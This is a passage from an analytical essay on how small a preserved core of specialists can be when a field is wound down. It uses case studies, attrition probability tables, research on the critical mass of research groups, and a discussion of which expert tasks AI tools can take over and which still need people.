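| Production lines (Stinger missile) | Stored tools; staff unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18, with some foreign orders | Yes, in 2022 | No deliveries expected for about four years |
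| Smallpox vaccine factory | One working production line | Unknown | $42.5 million at first | 18 | Not for smallpox | Steady deliveries; ability to expand unknown |
| UN inspectors for Iraq | 58 staff, 230 on the roster | About a third of peak staff | About $12 million (later figure) | 3 | Yes, in 2002 | In Baghdad within three weeks |
| Reserve corps (Ready Reserve) | About 95 reservists | 24% of the target | $34,000 each, as budgeted | Little or none | Yes, 37 times by early 2023 | Useful relief staff; growth stalled |
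| Asteroid defence | Fewer than 20 projects; staff unknown | About 1% of the 2024 budget | $4 million | 8 | Yes, from 2010 | Budget grew about 70-fold, mostly for one telescope |
| Nuclear-risk research | Ten organisations | About 28% of MacArthur's usual giving | About $4.3 million | About 3 | Not yet at full strength | Some new funding; number of specialists lost unknown |

StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, gives the inspectors' staff numbers for June 2002, a few months before Iraq let the inspectors in. The roster then had 230 names, compared with 383 after the invasion, and only 80 people had taken the month-long training course. The commission passed its one real test with a much smaller reserve than the one the Security Council gave up in 2007.

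Four of the shares lie between 24% and about a third, but they measure different things (designers, staff, a recruitment target and dollars). Their similarity is a coincidence and gives funders no reason to keep a quarter of a field. NASA's share is tiny only because its budget later grew so much, and nobody in 2009 could have known what full strength would be.

The costs are also hard to compare, because they depend on what one counts. The $42.5 million for smallpox covers only the original vaccine contract. Emergent BioSolutions reported about $400 million of orders for 2024 and 2025, or about $200 million a year, to support smallpox and mpox preparedness, including a treatment for the vaccine's side effects.

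The cases are more consistent on what a core should do while it waits. Astronomers kept observing, vaccine workers kept making vaccine, and the inspectors trained and studied old files. All three groups could do their jobs when asked. The Stinger production line, which had mostly stored tools and some obsolete parts, took years to restart.

None of the seven cases shows the minimum size for a core, because nobody reduced a core one person at a time until it failed. A funder has to estimate the minimum in some other way.

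### Counting the specialties nobody else employs

RAND reached its figure of 200 British designers by listing specialties and leaving out those that other work would sustain. A funder can do the same in any field by listing every skill the field would need at full size, crossing off those that other employers maintain, and keeping people who have the remaining skills.

Job titles are a poor guide to which specialties a core can leave out. According to RAND, the two American submarine shipyards named 14 specialties that other ship programmes use much less or not at all. Some, such as silencing and atmosphere control, are obviously unusual. Others belong to ordinary professions, but a structural engineer who designs surface ships doesn't have the same knowledge as one who designs submarines. A country may have thousands of epidemiologists, most of whom study heart disease or cancer and have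 never investigated an outbreak.

Considering how long each skill takes to learn can shorten the list further. Electric Boat found that nearly 40% of its 639 technical skills take at least five years to develop. A funder who could wait five years for a field to recover might stop maintaining the other 60%, as long as someone could still teach them. That would leave about 250 skills to maintain, and one person can have many of them.

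Two funders could also divide the list. RAND described an arrangement in which Britain and the United States would each keep only some submarine specialties and lend them to the other. Both cores would be smaller, but neither country could design a submarine alone. Foundations that divided a field this way would also depend on each other, which is risky given what happened to nuclear funding.

A list of specialties still doesn't tell the funder how many people to keep in each. That depends mostly on how fast they leave.

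### How many people each specialty needs

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of leaving each year and nobody replaces them. The chance that a given person is still there after eight years is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the chance that they have left is 57%. If people leave independently, a specialty with n people is empty after eight years with probability 0.57^n. The chance that all of 20 specialties survive is then

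(1 − 0.57^n)^20

The table gives this chance for eight years and for a shorter and a longer wait.

| People in each specialty | Total people | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 67% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 97% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 200 | over 99% | 93% | 12% |

A core that could easily keep all 20 specialties for three years may have almost no chance of keeping them all for eight, though losing one specialty does not mean losing the field. After eight years, the funder should expect to lose about four specialties with three people in each, about one with five, and probably none with ten. Doubling the core from 100 people to 200 therefore saves about one specialty, which the funder might be able to rebuild for much less than the salaries of the extra 100 people.

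The British core averages 11 people per specialty, close to the ten at which this calculation gives a good result. But RAND didn't use this calculation, and some specialties had only a few people, so the agreement is partly luck.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how many leave each year. RAND's hypothetical shipyard loses 3% of its staff a year, not counting retirements. At that rate, three people in each specialty have an 82% chance of preserving all 20 specialties for eight years. If 10% left each year, the funder would need eight people in each specialty to do as well. Using long contracts and interesting work to keep people could be much cheaper than paying five more salaries per specialty.

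Hiring replacements helps even more. Suppose 10% still leave each year, but the funder replaces them and the newcomers are ready by the end of the year. A specialty of three disappears only if all three people leave in the same year, which has a probability of 0.1^3, or one in 1,000. This could happen in any of 20 specialties in any of eight years, so the probability that all the specialties survive is 0.999^160, or 85%. That is nearly as high with 60 people as it is with 200 and no replacements.

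The speed of replacement matters too. If finding and training a newcomer takes two years, the chance falls from 85% to about 58%. (This counts each two-year period separately and assumes that every team is complete at the start of it.)

A field can replace the experts it loses only while it still has someone to teach beginners. In one of RAND's examples, each expert can teach three people, so two experts can train only six of 15 beginners, or 40%. The funder also has to find beginners. The number of nuclear engineering programmes at American universities fell by about half in the 30 years to 2007, which made submarine designers harder to replace however much the shipyard offered to pay.

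All these numbers depend on the assumption that people leave independently of one another. In practice, people often leave together, because their employer closes the programme, their grant ends or they reach retirement age around the same time. At Electric Boat, only 16% of the testing engineers were 40 or younger.

Suppose each specialty has a single employer, and each employer has a 2% chance each year of closing its team. The chance that all 20 teams stay open for eight years is 0.98^160, or about 4%, and hiring more people into the same teams doesn't raise it. If the funder splits each specialty between two employers who decide independently, the chance that every specialty keeps at least one team rises to about 64%. (Both figures leave out individual resignations.) So a funder with money for six people in a specialty should usually pay for three in each of two places. If both places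 depend on that funder's grant, however, all the teams could still close if the funder changes its mind.

### Critical mass in research groups

A team can keep all its members and still be too small to do good work. Many universities believe that research groups need a "critical mass". Kenna and Berche (2010) tried to measure it in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*.

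Kenna and Berche used Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which the university funding bodies had research graded by subject. They turned each group's grades into one quality score, using the weights in England's funding formula. World-leading work counted in full, internationally excellent work for three-sevenths, internationally recognised work for one-seventh, and anything below that for nothing. They then compared the scores with the number of researchers in each group.

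Their model adds up what each researcher can do alone and what each pair can add by working together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

a × N + b × N(N − 1)/2

where a is the average strength of one researcher and b is the average benefit from a pair. Dividing by N gives a quality per person of a + b(N − 1)/2, which rises in a straight line as the group grows. But nobody can work closely with 80 colleagues. Above a certain size, which Kenna and Berche call the breakpoint, they expect the group to split into smaller ones and the line to become much flatter. They estimated the breakpoint in each discipline by fitting one straight line below it and another above it.

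They define critical mass as half the breakpoint. If the quality of a group of N researchers is a₁ + b₁N below the breakpoint and a₂ + b₂N above it, one more researcher adds about a₁ + 2b₁N or a₂ + 2b₂N to the group's total strength (quality times N). These two gains are equal when N = (a₂ − a₁)/(2(b₁ − b₂)), which is half the size at which the quality lines cross. Above the critical mass, a new researcher therefore adds more strength to a medium-sized group than to a large one.

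| Discipline | Critical mass | Variation in quality the model explains |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 29% |
| Agriculture, veterinary and food science | 4.9 ± 1.4 | 52% |
| Economics | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 59% |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Biology | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| Politics and international studies | 12.5 ± 2.1 | 54% |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
| Geography, Earth and environmental science | 15.2 ± 1.4 | 66% |
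| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% |

Good groups attract people and money, so quality may produce size. Kenna and Berche accept that success attracts members, but think this effect is weaker than the effect of size on quality. They argue that if quality produced size, groups would keep growing as their quality rose, and there would be no breakpoint.

That reply depends on a clear breakpoint, and some disciplines don't have one. In chemistry a single straight line fits the data about as well as two, and the evidence for a bend is also weak in agriculture, economics and sociology. Even a clear bend could have a cause other than group size. A rich university might have bigger groups, but also better equipment and lighter teaching loads, which could improve its research up to the point where more money makes little difference. The data come from a single assessment, so they can't show what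 happens to a group when it loses five people.

For the same reason, they can't show that small groups die out, although Kenna and Berche describe groups below the critical mass as vulnerable to extinction. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper by the same team, states that high-quality research is possible in a group of any size. The smallest applied mathematics group in the 2008 exercise had one member.

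These thresholds are therefore poor minimums for a core, whose main job is to preserve skills, but they are a reason to give its members colleagues. Four specialists on nuclear arsenals are well below the threshold of 12.5 for politics and international studies. They would probably do better work in a department of 20 than in an office of their own, and the department would pay for the other 16 people.

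### What AI tools can take over

AI has already changed which skills are hard to replace. In 2007 Electric Boat listed five skills that needed at least a master's degree and ten years of experience, including developing and maintaining engineering software. Two others needed a doctorate and ten years of experience, and one of those was writing code to simulate fluid flow.

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to a different programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt one of its systems as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reported that one engineer did most of this with support from a team, and that the AI bill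 was about $120,000. The engineer thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

A core with an old epidemic model may no longer need to employ the last person who understands its code. If the program still runs, an AI agent can rewrite it and compare the new results with the old ones. Checking whether the model was right to begin with is much harder. A rewritten simulation of the smoke from burning cities can reproduce the old output perfectly and still start from a bad assumption about how much would burn, so the core needs a scientist who can question that assumption.

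AI also reduces the number of people needed to search old records. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. But CNN (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre also thought people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Still, few small teams could search that much data in a day without AI.

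AI agents make archives easier to search and therefore more valuable, but they can only search what people have kept. This strengthens the case for storing raw data and working notes, even those a small staff would never have had time to read. The UN inspectors' archive has hundreds of audio and video tapes, according to The Herald. AI could transcribe and index them in days.

The evidence on training newcomers is more mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI system that suggested replies. Those with the system solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced workers gained most. Workers with the system and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. This is encouraging for a core that has recorded its experts at work, because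 the system was trained on past conversations.

But doing a job with AI doesn't necessarily teach someone how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. A core that trains its replacements this way could have staff who seem competent until they meet a problem the AI can't solve.

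If AI does speed up training, it makes small teams less likely to lose a specialty. In the earlier example, cutting the time to replace someone from two years to one raised the chance of keeping all 20 specialties from 58% to 85%, with the team still at 60 people.

AI could also let each person cover two related specialties. If the same 60 people worked in ten groups of six, with each group covering two specialties, the chance that all 20 specialties last eight years would rise from 2% to 71%, even if nobody replaced those who left. This seems a better use of AI than cutting a team from three people to one, which would save two salaries but lose the specialty if that person resigned. The calculation assumes that people can learn a second specialty well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

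### What still needs a person

A core preserves, among other things, permissions that governments give to particular people and places. An agency can install AI on a classified network, but someone with a security clearance has to decide what it may read and take responsibility for what it does. AI can't apply for new clearances if a field loses everyone who has one.

The UN inspectors' files show how awkward this can be. Their spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information that could help someone make weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*. The commission published a summary of its history in June 2006 but needed another year to release the full version, because it had to remove the dangerous parts. AI could probably do a first pass at removing them in a few days, but somebody would have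 to let it read instructions for making nerve agents, and an expert would have to check that it had missed nothing.

Licensing also limits how much time AI can save. The FDA first approved ACAM2000 in 2007, as CIDRAP notes, but moving production to a new site still required more trial data. AI can write the application and check the records, but it can't shorten a trial by much if the regulator wants to see how people respond over several months.

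Physical skill is also hard to store in a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted basic biology tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit. Even then, a laboratory would need people who had practised the work by hand, at least until robots can do it.

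Trust may be the hardest thing to replace. A Russian official who has known an American scientist for 15 years may answer a call during a crisis. The same official would have good reason to assume that anything they told an American company's AI could reach the American government. AI can translate, prepare the scientist for the call and keep a record of past meetings, which would all help a successor, but it can't make the official answer the call.

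Governments could change some of these rules. A regulator might accept AI-run inspections, and officials who use AI every day may come to trust it more. But a funder who closed a field now would be betting that such changes arrive before it wants the field back. That is a poor bet, because the funder would mostly want the field back if AI progress had been slow.

### Whether people, data or relationships set the minimum

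In asteroid defence, the need to collect data determines how small the core can be. AI should further reduce the already small central staff, but it can't recover observations that nobody made, so cutting telescope time would do more damage than cutting analysts.

AI may be able to take over much of the calculation and drafting in submarine design. A shipyard would still need engineers who can judge whether all the parts will work together, and at least two or three engineers in each specialty it could not hire for elsewhere.

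Missile and vaccine production also depend on people with hands-on experience, but they need suppliers and regulators too. The core must therefore be large enough to keep making the product and buying its parts, which may make it much larger than the smallest team that knows how to make the product.

A roster and an archive keep weapons inspectors and their data available fairly cheaply, but no core can guarantee that a government will let inspectors into its country. A few permanent staff need to maintain contact with governments and laboratories so that a team can leave as soon as it has permission.

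In nuclear-risk research, the minimum size of the core depends on relationships. AI can help with warhead counts, climate models and treaty archives, but an unofficial channel to another government depends on particular people at both ends. If only one person on the funder's side knows the counterparts, there is a 43% chance that this person will still be there after eight years. If two people know them, and the funder replaces anyone who leaves and introduces the successor within a year, there is about a 92% chance that the channel never loses both at once over the same period. Two people for each important country is a sensible minimum, even if AI leaves them with less to do.

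Pandemic preparedness requires laboratory staff with regular practice and current licences, data that are constantly updated, and contacts abroad, because early warning of an outbreak may come from a foreign doctor who knows whom to call. The first posts to protect are those that hospitals and universities would not fill, namely specialists in unusual pathogens and people whom foreign health officials already trust.
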